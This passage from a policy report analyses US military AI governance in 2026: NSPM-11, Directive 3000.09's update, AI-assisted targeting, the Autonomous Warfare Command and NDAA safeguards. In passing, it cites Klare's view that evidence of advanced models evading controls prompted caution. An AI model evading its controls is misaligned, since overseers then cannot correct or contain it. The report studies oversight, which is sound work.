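Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It encourages developers to submit powerful new models for a 30-day government review before release (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). The NSA decides which models are advanced enough to qualify for review (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). The review is meant to find flaws early enough for developers to fix them.

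Biden had also relied on voluntary tests before release, but he gave the leading role to the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, while the NSA did classified testing for hacking risks. Trump's order gives the NSA a larger role. If the NSA shared its findings, military testers working to Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models could start up to a month earlier, but it is unclear whether it shares them.

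Participation is formally voluntary, but a developer might reasonably hesitate to refuse because the administration used export controls to restrict an Anthropic model the same month.

### Disagreement over what changed

Readers of NSPM-11 disagreed about whether it loosened or tightened the rules, partly because they compared it with different documents.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, compares the memorandum with NSM-25, relying mainly on the clause that rescinded NSM-25 and its framework. EPIC argues that Trump told agencies to respect rights but gave them little guidance on how to do so. It also objects to wording about the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens too.

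EPIC is right about the framework. When EPIC published its statement on June 9, the White House could have answered that a new governance policy was coming, but that answer has weakened since September. The concern about the phrase "American citizens" is less serious legally because a memorandum cannot take away constitutional or statutory rights. The wording could still lead officials to take less care with noncitizens' data.

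Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" than in Trump's 2025 policies. He cites the testing requirement, the ban on unlawful surveillance, the power to terminate contracts and the June 2 order. The comparison holds up on testing. Hegseth's January strategy had listed testing among the obstacles to remove, while Trump now required it for all AI in national security. Klare attributes the change to evidence that advanced models had evaded controls, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the dispute with Anthropic. But the termination clause is weak evidence of caution about AI, because it restrains suppliers and not the officials who use their models.

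The two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations take a middle position. Nguyen relies on the assurance pillar in praising Trump for treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. He also contrasts Biden's use of a civilian standards body for testing with Trump's decision to bring testing in-house, but he overstates the difference. Under NSM-25, agencies already judged for themselves whether a model suited national security work. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance.

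Horowitz finds "more continuity than change", relying on the accountability pillar, which keeps people responsible for what AI does. He considers an update of Directive 3000.09 sensible in principle. His description fits the measures on buying, computing and staff much better than it fits the prohibited uses. Crowell & Moring were more wary of the update, which they thought could radically change American policy on autonomous weapons. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update compressed testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego 2026).

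In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomed NSPM-11's updates to military AI policy and its plans to hire more technical experts.

Horowitz mainly questions whether the Trump White House respects outside checks, because a system that depends on human accountability works only if the people who enforce it do. Under NSPM-11, those people are mostly commanders, agency heads and the president's own advisers. Biden's framework also relied on the executive branch to police itself, but it included a written list of forbidden uses against which others could judge officials' conduct.

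## Rules for autonomous weapons and AI in targeting

In NSPM-11, Trump gave Hegseth until September 3, 2026 to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and told him to review it every year. Three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had neither published nor announced a new version. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. He has 30 days to describe any change to the defense committees in Congress and give his reasons, so they should know which happened.

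The 2023 directive is therefore still the only public version, and outsiders cannot tell how an update would change its rules on human judgment, senior review and testing, or its definitions. The order gives few clues. In the White House text, Trump asked for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for consistency with the memorandum's four pillars. Officials could use those pillars to justify either shortening the senior review, by citing the instruction to remove unnecessary barriers, or keeping it, by citing the demand for rigorous testing. The order does not mention human judgment, but dropping that requirement would be awkward because elsewhere in the memorandum Trump criticizes rivals for using autonomous technology with little regard for "appropriate human oversight".

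One drawback of the new yearly review is that each revision could change what OpenAI's contract allows, because the contract ties its limit on autonomous weapons partly to Pentagon policy.

### What officials have said

A Pentagon official defended the existing policy in a June statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official said the Pentagon maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

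As the Congressional Research Service explains, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that choose their own targets, whether an operator supervises them ("on the loop") or not ("out of the loop"). The directive does not require a person "in the loop" for every weapon; that term applies only to semi-autonomous weapons.

The official may have been describing practice rather than policy. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the national security law site Just Security, found no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no direct Pentagon statement that it hasn't. If Hegseth wrote the official's sentence into the new directive, American policy would become much stricter than it was under Biden.

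Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill makes killing easier, and so makes it easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, was more concerned about keeping up with adversaries, and expected any policy on AI to be out of date within about six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the last revision of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, was less worried than Gallego. He said officials had drafted the current version so that it could adapt to new technology, and he trusted the military to insist on weapons that work.

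Horowitz's point about reliability applies well to weapons that might attack their own side, since no commander wants those, but less well to errors that mostly harm foreign civilians, which commanders have less immediate reason to notice.

### Unclear definitions

Just Security argues that the directive needs clearer definitions rather than a rewrite. One unclear term is "specific target group". An operator can select such a group for a semi-autonomous weapon without senior review.

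If a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, the tanks may have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The swarm would then have to work out on its own which tanks belonged to the formation the operator selected. If it is allowed to do so, it is making the kind of choice that elsewhere makes a weapon autonomous, but without the review that autonomous weapons undergo. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack. The Pentagon could fix much of this by adding a sentence or two on how long a target selection lasts and what happens when a group disperses.

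Another problem is that the same drone can fall into either category. Anduril's Altius drones can recognize and track targets and coordinate as a swarm, and the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But in 2023 its chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target. The drones were therefore operating as semi-autonomous weapons, but the military could make them autonomous without buying new ones.

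Classifying weapons by what they can do would close that gap but would cover many weapons. Israel's Harpy drone, which has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably already meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Classifying weapons by how units use them is more practical, but it works only if reviewers find out when a unit changes its procedures.

The directive is also hard to apply to AI agents. Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the military, uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps alongside human staff. Just Security describes where such systems fall under the directive as unclear and calls for the update to settle this.

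### A language model that ranks targets

Suppose a headquarters gives a language model satellite images, intercepted messages and drone reports. The model lists 300 possible targets, ranks them by importance and writes a short justification for each. An officer reads every entry and approves or rejects it, and aircraft then strike the approved targets.

The 2023 directive probably does not cover this model, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. It may cover the missiles, but they would count as semi-autonomous at most, since a person selected the targets. The directive's requirements for realistic testing and an interface that operators can easily understand would therefore apply to the missiles but not to the model, even though the model largely determined which sites the officer considered. Other rules still apply, including the law of war and the Pentagon's September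 2026 software instruction, which requires performance benchmarks for AI.

According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon was reportedly using AI in the war with Iran to recommend hundreds of targets, locate and rank them, and evaluate whether attacking them was legal. The legal evaluation is the most worrying use, because an officer who relies on the same system to choose a target and to judge whether attacking it is legal loses an independent check.

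The speed of these systems also affects how meaningful human approval is. GZERO Media (2026) cites figures from Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software. The system takes in more than 179 data feeds, and it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 with them. Manson argues that staff are losing the ability to cross-check what they approve, although the military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning from critics at a Washington hearing in September.

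Whether the warning holds depends on how many targets there are and how many officers review them. Ten officers, each working one twelve-hour shift, would have less than a minute and a half per target to review 5,000 targets. A hundred officers would have about 14 minutes per target. The 5,000 figure is the system's capacity, not the number of attacks, so the real workload may be much lighter. But the directive sets no minimum time or staffing for approving a target, so both cases count as human selection.

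Even with more time, officers would not catch every error. Early in the war, according to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. There is no public proof that AI picked the school, but a model working from the same data would have repeated the mistake, and an officer who saw only its summary would have had little reason to doubt it.

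### Treating the software as a weapon

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes to close this gap by counting software that assigns targets to drones and orders them to attack as an autonomous weapon in its own right. The paper notes that the directive already defines autonomy by function, not hardware, and argues that such software is selecting and engaging targets. It adds that NSPM-11 requires AI systems, not only munitions, to be controllable.

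The proposal would have a limited effect on the ranking model. Bondar and Mande define software as an autonomous weapon only if it can select and engage targets by itself. The model in the example cannot, because an officer approves every target. If the Pentagon classed it as a weapon at all, it would probably class it as semi-autonomous. Engineers would then have to test it realistically and make its output understandable to operators, which would be an improvement, but senior officials would still not have to review it.

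Bondar and Mande also describe the scope more broadly, as any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That wording would cover the ranking model, but it might also cover software that decides which unit gets ammunition first. Senior officials could not review all such programs carefully, so the review would soon become a formality. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates, ranks or assigns targets.

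The distinction matters more if the headquarters changes one setting so that the model sends each target straight to an armed drone and the officer has 30 seconds to stop the attack. The drone is then autonomous under the existing directive, because no person selected its target. Reviewers would have to examine the drone, but they might treat the model that chose the target as outside their job. The CSIS definition would clearly include the model in the review.

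Bondar and Mande want the military to experiment with autonomy immediately, during training, and to measure where it fails. They argue partly that Russia is learning faster, but their evidence is inconsistent. They write that no one has fielded a completely autonomous drone, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The case for testing targeting software does not depend on which claim is true.

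Another option is to keep the current definitions and fund more evaluation. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recommends that the CDAO fund data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. It also recommends that other units learn from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers develop AI tools together. These teams would help evaluate the ranking model regardless of its legal category. But a commander or a later Secretary could cut the teams more easily than a requirement in a directive.

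### The revised targeting doctrine

Joint doctrine, the armed forces' common guidance on how to fight, does not override a directive, but it shapes how staff train and what they regard as normal. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a French-language account, adds that Bloomberg relied on internal documents and that the revision would allow AI a larger role in choosing targets. The Pentagon has not released the text.

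According to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language summary from Russian state media, the doctrine states that humans initiate actions under current rules, but it raises the possibility of moving to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control. It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' success with AI might require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which serves the country's top military officers, said the revision resulted from a comprehensive study lasting several years.

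SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a software company's blog post, describes the doctrine as already moving people from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. Sputnik's summary supports the weaker claim that the doctrine's drafters foresee such a change. The weaker claim is safer because the doctrine's wording has reached the public mostly through secondhand accounts and translation.

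The passage matters even as a forecast because "human control" could describe two different arrangements. If a person has to initiate an attack, nothing happens until someone is convinced that the target is right. If AI initiates it instead and a person can only intervene, the attack goes ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop it in time, so a tired officer who does nothing permits a strike.

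Directive 3000.09 would still apply, and such a weapon would need senior review unless an exemption or waiver covered it. The Pentagon approved the doctrine about two months before Trump ordered the directive's update, so the doctrine may have anticipated a change in weapons policy. Its forecast will matter less than whether the update makes such systems easier to approve.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who oversees special operations forces, can imagine AI determining what to hit, SecurityWeek reported, but people would first need confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". This is a sensible condition, and that confidence would have to come from testing.

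### New organizations for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has changed its organizations faster than its rules. Much of the hurry comes from the war in Ukraine. According to CSIS, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, yet a typical strike with a single small drone can take three to six people. Autonomy would let one person direct many drones and let a drone continue its mission after jamming cuts its radio link.

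The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the first of the new bodies, replaced Replicator, a Biden-era drone program, in late 2025. It began with $225 million. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it, about 240 times as much.

In the summer of 2026, Hegseth issued a memo creating a manager for buying both offensive and defensive unmanned systems, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* at the start of July. A single manager could stop the services from buying drones that cannot work together, a problem that Bondar and Mande consider one of the main American weaknesses.

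In April, Hegseth told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which would sit beneath an existing combatant command. On September 30, he announced a larger command in a speech at Quantico, Virginia (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service would also set up its own component.

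Project Agincourt is the team that has a year to build the command. Hegseth named it after the battle of 1415, in which English archers defeated a larger French army. Owen West, on leave from the Defense Innovation Unit, is its chief executive, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who developed unmanned systems, is its chief operating officer. Both report directly to Hegseth. In a memo of November 30, described by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, they set four dates:

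- by December 4, 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics;
- by December 31, confer with Congress about the command's powers, including its power to buy equipment;
- by January 7, 2027, send Trump the Pentagon's choice for the first permanent commander;
- by October 1, 2027, reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin its basic work.

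The first deadline passed the day before this report's coverage ends, and there was no public word on whether the team had met it. Meeting the later deadlines depends partly on Congress. Vincent notes that a new unified combatant command needs authorization in law, and Hegseth also wants "service-like authorities" for it. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. He could probably start work that way, but the result would be weaker than the command he announced, and a later Secretary could dissolve it more easily.

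None of these bodies can approve an autonomous weapon under the 2023 directive. Senior reviewers still do that, with advice from a working group that includes lawyers, the CDAO and the central test office. This separation is valuable because the command's mission, as West and Strasiser describe it, emphasizes rapid building, combat power and low cost. But a command with a four-star leader and a large budget would press hard for quick approvals, and Hegseth cut the test office, one of the reviewers' main sources of independent advice, in 2025.

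### International commitments on human control

The directive also matters abroad because the United States brings the directive's definitions to talks on autonomous weapons, which it has joined since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations want a ban, which the US government does not support. In a 2018 paper, the government argued that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and reduce civilian casualties. That is possible, but only if the systems identify targets well, which would have to be tested.

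In November 2023, the State Department issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and 58 countries had endorsed it a year later. The United Nations had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Just Security attributes the lack of one partly to disagreement over how to define such weapons. The talks work by consensus, so any participating country can block an agreement. American negotiators will also find it hard to defend a definition that the Pentagon is still revising.

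## What Congress required and proposed

While the Pentagon's revision of Directive 3000.09 stayed out of public view, both chambers of Congress drafted their own rules for autonomous weapons, none of which had become law by early December 2026. The AI rules Congress has enacted are in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law on December 18, 2025. They mostly require the Pentagon to write policies and send reports.

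### The fiscal 2026 act

The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and on Basumallik and colleagues.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Key date |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell the defense committees in writing when it waives Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after each waiver |
| 1507 | Send Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber test teams | Before any such cut |
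| 1513 | Write security standards for AI and apply them to contractors | Status report due June 16, 2026 |
| 1532 | Stop using AI from DeepSeek and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers | None |
| 1533 | Write one framework for assessing AI models, then assess its major systems | June 1, 2027 and January 1, 2028 |
| 1534 | Set up isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI | Task force due April 1, 2026 |
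| 1535 | Form a committee of senior officials on advanced AI | Report due January 31, 2027 |

Section 1533 comes closest to a general legal duty to test AI models. A team led by the CDAO must write a framework that covers performance, testing, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles. Congress set no minimum standard for models to meet, so a lenient framework could satisfy the law. But the CDAO cannot lawfully leave the ethical principles out of the framework, although a Secretary could still rewrite them. Three weeks after the act became law, Hegseth told the CDAO to bring its AI guidance into line with a strategy that never mentions the principles.

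The duty to assess applies only to systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research or testing. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but a model that ranks targets for 200 officers at one headquarters would not. Basumallik and colleagues likewise object that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. The Pentagon also has until January 2028 to finish its first assessments, and by then developers will have replaced most of the models it uses today.

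The steering committee in section 1535 is to plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Led by the Deputy Secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, it must propose safeguards that keep "appropriate human decision-making" and assess what rivals are building. Congress gave it no staff or budget and required only one meeting every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before its report is due. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the Pentagon's plans. At the end of June there was no public sign that the committee existed, though the Pentagon does not have to announce it.

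Section 1513 requires officials to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security risks, such as an enemy corrupting a model's training data. Hegseth's January strategy had already favored speed. Lawfare notes that the standards will become requirements in all relevant contracts, which would give them more force than guidance.

The fiscal 2024 act required a 30-day notice of changes to Directive 3000.09, and a fiscal 2025 provision required annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Section 1061 also requires the Pentagon to give Congress its reasons for each waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. This notice must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. The Pentagon does not have to tell Congress if it later extends the waiver.

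Congress did little in this act to reverse Hegseth's cut to the weapons-testing office. The act includes the duty to request adequate money for the office, and section 1507 protects some "red teams", which attack the military's own systems to find weaknesses. That protection covers cyber testing and would not protect an expert who checks whether a drone can recognize a tank.

### The fiscal 2027 bill

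The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4, 2026, after debates that Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) describes as politically charged, including one on the Iran war. The full House passed the bill 216 to 212 in July, largely along party lines, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026).

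The Senate committee approved its own bill on June 10 by 18 votes to 9, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. On July 14, a motion to begin debate in the full Senate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributes the result to Democrats' opposition to Trump's handling of the Iran war. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records another motion on July 27 to take up the bill.

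In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill the House had passed with the one the Senate committee had approved, which suggests that the full Senate had not acted. By early December there was no public sign of a final text. That is not unusually late, since negotiators published the previous year's compromise on December 7 (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025), and it became law eleven days later.

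### The Senate committee's weapons rules

The Senate committee would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the fullest account. The text keeps the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its review by senior officials, and adds more detail:

- operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control;
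- the weapon must keep records of which targets it selected and why;
- the central test office must ensure that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts;
- the Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

The repository would hold records of such errors, which the White House's AI Action Plan did not require anyone to keep. The testing requirement may be hard to meet because the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds.

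Applied strictly, the first requirement could rule out drones that keep operating after jamming cuts their radio link, because nobody can then supervise or stop them. The committee probably did not intend that, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology.

Another part came from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, introduced on June 4. The bill would set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. The committee took substantial portions of it, along with most of a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Under the combined text, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

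According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Kelly's provision would block the removal of people from the "kill chain", effectively overriding Trump's order to update the directive. It would limit what Hegseth could put in an update but would not require a person to approve every target. A commander who releases a weapon that then finds its own target can meet the existing standard, and could plausibly claim responsibility for the attack under the new one.

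### The House version

A May subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to rewrite its own policy. The draft lists subjects for the policy to cover, such as operator override and traceability, but leaves the content to the Secretary. The full committee's version also called for procedures to identify the people who authorize, supervise and end each use of force.

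The House draft sets weaker requirements for the content of the rules than the Senate's, but its rules would cover more kinds of AI, including AI that recommends targets or would "materially influence" decisions about using force. Under the House draft, a language model that ranks 300 targets for an officer to approve would clearly need rules of its own. The 2023 directive probably does not cover such a model.

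The same draft would codify Hegseth's 30-day goal for deploying new models, but with more safeguards than he set. The goal would apply only to central platforms such as GenAI.mil, existing testing requirements would still apply, and the CDAO would have to track each model's performance and security. Another section would create a program for reporting AI incidents, so both committees supported some form of incident reporting.

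### The senior review under a directive and under a statute

Suppose Hegseth wants to field a drone swarm that chooses its own targets, and the senior reviewers have not seen convincing test results.

| Hegseth's option | With the review in a directive | With the review in the Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the review | He can, if he explains the change to Congress within 30 days | He cannot, unless Congress changes the law |
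| Have his deputy waive it for this swarm | Possible for "urgent military need", with notice to Congress within 30 days | Unclear, because the text does not address waivers |
| Press the reviewers to approve the swarm | Possible | Possible |

The main change, shown in the first row, is that under the statute the Secretary would need Congress to pass a law to end the review. Under the directive, Congress learns that the review has ended and then has to pass a law to restore it, probably over a veto. The waiver is the statute's weak point. Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the existing waiver would survive the Senate text, and a Pentagon lawyer would surely argue that it does. Neither the directive nor the statute protects reviewers from pressure by the Secretary they work for.

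A statute could also affect AI companies' contracts. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy "requires human control", and the directive arguably does not require it. If Congress required weapons to allow manual control, OpenAI would have a better argument that its limit applies.

### Surveillance, nuclear weapons and suppliers

Sources describe the Senate committee's surveillance ban differently. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) says it would stop the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. NOTUS describes a ban on tracking "constitutionally protected groups or individuals". The second description is probably more accurate, because a ban covering everyone in the country would stop the military from using AI to track a foreign spy near an American base.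 The Arms Control Association says the committee's wording is less specific than that of other Democratic senators' bills.

Even a narrow ban would apply more widely than a company's terms, such as Anthropic's restriction, which covered only Claude. If Congress made it illegal to profile a city's residents with AI, every "any lawful use" contract would exclude that use without any company having to negotiate.

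The nuclear provision would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. The provision would restore part of the rule Trump rescinded in June, but not the part about informing the president's decision. The committee's bill does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

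Supply chain designations got less attention. The table of contents of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists section 812, on information about supply chain risk, and section 831, which creates a "Supply Chain Risk Management Integration Cell". Neither title suggests a limit on the Secretary's power to exclude an American company. The committee finished its bill more than three months before the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion, so it could not have responded to the court's broad definition of a risk, but negotiators still could.

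Section 917 of the bill would also create a robotics and autonomous systems command. This would give Hegseth much of the legal basis he needs for his Autonomous Warfare Command, so he has his own reason to want the bill to pass.

### Arguments for and against a law

Supporters want rules that outlast one Secretary. Gillibrand told NOTUS that current law was not keeping up with AI and that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Michael Horowitz is not especially worried about the directive's update, but he thinks Congress could make a difference by writing a requirement for human decisions about force into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that section 1533 of the 2026 act would outlast one Secretary, and says it helped keep the section in the act.

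The democratic argument is that elected lawmakers should decide in public how large a role machines may have in killing. Some of the Pentagon's own reasoning supports this. Officials objected to Anthropic's terms on the grounds that a private company should not write the military's rules, which is a reason for Congress to write them.

Senator Mike Rounds warned that AI policy quickly goes out of date, which is a reason not to write the rules into law, especially while adversaries field new capabilities. A Pentagon official argued that existing rules are enough because the military obeys the law and its own policies, and responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

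Rounds's warning applies more strongly to technical detail, such as a rule on how an operator must be able to stop a drone, than to the senior review or the incident repository, which would work much the same whatever model a weapon uses. The Pentagon's argument is less convincing because it relies on policies that are not settled. Trump has ordered the Pentagon to update the main one and then review it every year.

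Basumallik and colleagues suggest a compromise in which detailed rules expire after one or two years unless Congress renews them, and the Pentagon keeps some power to waive them. Since Congress passes a defense act every year, it would have a regular chance to fix mistakes. But safeguards would be less durable, because opponents could end one by blocking its renewal.

The recorded votes are weak evidence of support for the AI rules, since each was on the whole bill or on whether to debate it. Democrats wrote most of the Senate text, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Kelly then voted against the bill that contained his own provision, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran. A month later, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill.

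## Whether safeguards were weakened or kept

Until Congress passes such rules, the safeguards on military AI depend on which policies the Pentagon keeps in force and who is left to apply them. Some observers think the administration has dismantled the safeguards since January 2025, while others think it has kept them and only removed delays. A third group thinks the rules remain formally in force but most of the people who enforced them have left.

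### The competing positions

The case that Hegseth dismantled the safeguards relies mainly on his January 2026 AI strategy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that he did not mention ethical use and treated the idea of responsible AI with suspicion. It argues that "any lawful use" terms hold AI only to the legal standard for force in general, whereas the Pentagon used to apply a higher one. Defense One overstates the higher standard by calling it "meaningful human control", since Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". The article concedes that Hegseth did not rescind the standard, but raises the concern that commanders will interpret it differently or ignore it. The privacy group EPIC made a similar case against NSPM-11, which repealed Biden's list of forbidden uses.

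Nguyen and Horowitz make the best case that the safeguards were kept. Nguyen reads NSPM-11 as requiring AI that is secure, tested before use, monitored while it runs, and easy to cut off when it fails. Agencies can end the contract of a supplier that falls short, so he sees the requirements as backed by a penalty. Horowitz sees mostly continuity with Biden's policy. Defense One's article lends this view some support, saying the 2026 strategy has much in common with Biden's 2023 one, which also pushed for rapid adoption of commercial models.

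Nguyen writes that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and Horowitz doubts that people will trust the Trump White House to carry out its own policy.

People who worked on protecting civilians argue that this condition has not been met. The Pentagon cannot legally close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence without Congress, but Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told ProPublica that it has "no mission or mandate or budget". Annett and Giordano warned in January 2026 that the military was adopting AI faster than it was developing norms and ways to hold people accountable.

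### Safeguard by safeguard

| Safeguard | January 2025 | December 2026 | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 ethical principles | In force, and repeated in Directive 3000.09 | No public withdrawal; the public text of the directive still repeats them | Nothing directly, but the January 2026 AI strategy told the CDAO to realign its guidance |
| Responsible AI strategy and toolkit | 64-task plan partly done; coordinating council dormant | Plan unfinished and short of staff; toolkit's status unclear | The January 2026 AI strategy redefined the term |
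| Limits on AI outside weapons | NSM-25's framework, with its main testing duties not yet due | Repealed, with no public replacement | NSPM-11, June 5, 2026 |
| Review of autonomous weapons | Required by Directive 3000.09 | Same public text; Congress must hear of each waiver | Fiscal 2026 defense act |
| Operational testing | Required by law; 126 authorized civilian posts | Still required by law; 45 civilian posts as of January 2026 | Hegseth's memo of May 27, 2025 |
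| Suppliers' limits | Several developers restrict weapons or surveillance uses | Suppliers on classified networks accept lawful-use terms; OpenAI keeps some limits | The January 2026 AI strategy, then new contracts |
| Statutes on military AI | Mostly duties to report to Congress | More reporting duties, and assessments of major AI systems due by 2028 | Fiscal 2026 defense act |
| Civilian harm offices | Just under 200 staff | About two dozen at the last public count | No announced decision |
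| Military lawyers | Review weapons and targets | Same duty, with new top lawyers in the Army and Air Force | Hegseth's dismissals in February 2025 |

The claim that the administration dismantled the safeguards fully fits only the limits on non-weapons uses of AI. The statutes grew slightly stronger. For testing and civilian protection, the legal duties remained but the staff shrank, which fits the argument that the safeguards "survive on paper." The review of autonomous weapons is harder to classify because nobody outside the government knows how often officials have used or waived it.

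### The ethical principles and their tools

The 2020 principles are probably still in effect. No public document rescinds them, Directive 3000.09 repeats them, and Congress required in December 2025 that a new framework for assessing AI models cover them.

The principles could still lose their effect if the CDAO weakens its guidance to match Hegseth's strategy. Engineers rarely work from the principles themselves, which are a few sentences long. They rely on the guidance to translate "reliable" into a number of test runs or an acceptable error rate. It is unclear whether the CDAO has rewritten the guidance.

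The 2022 Responsible AI plan was also still in effect in April 2026, when GAO audited its unfinished tasks. It is less clear what happened to the toolkit, the checklists and other aids that help project teams apply the principles. Most of the program's posts were vacant, so few people were available to refine it.

### The civilian harm offices

AI targeting depends on people who know what is on the ground. A model that ranks targets works from records, so if a database lists a clinic as a barracks, the model will likely treat it as a barracks unless someone corrects the entry or provides other information. The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response program put specialists in the major commands to study civilian life in combat zones. According to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), some of them also acted as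 a "red team" that argued against planned strikes.

The program began with an August 2022 action plan of 133 tasks. Congress has written two of the program's foundations into law, requiring the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to operate the Center of Excellence, which trains staff and collects data. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives. The department had also built a data platform that was on track to open that October. The program had problems before Trump took office, including slow hiring and a steering committee that did not assign responsibility for the tasks until December 2024, but it was further along than the Responsible AI plan.

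The Daily Herald reported that officials received an order on the first day of Trump's term to plan the center's "disestablishment". In February, the acting policy chief and the Army's civilian leadership each proposed major changes, and the Army wanted Congress to repeal the law behind the program.

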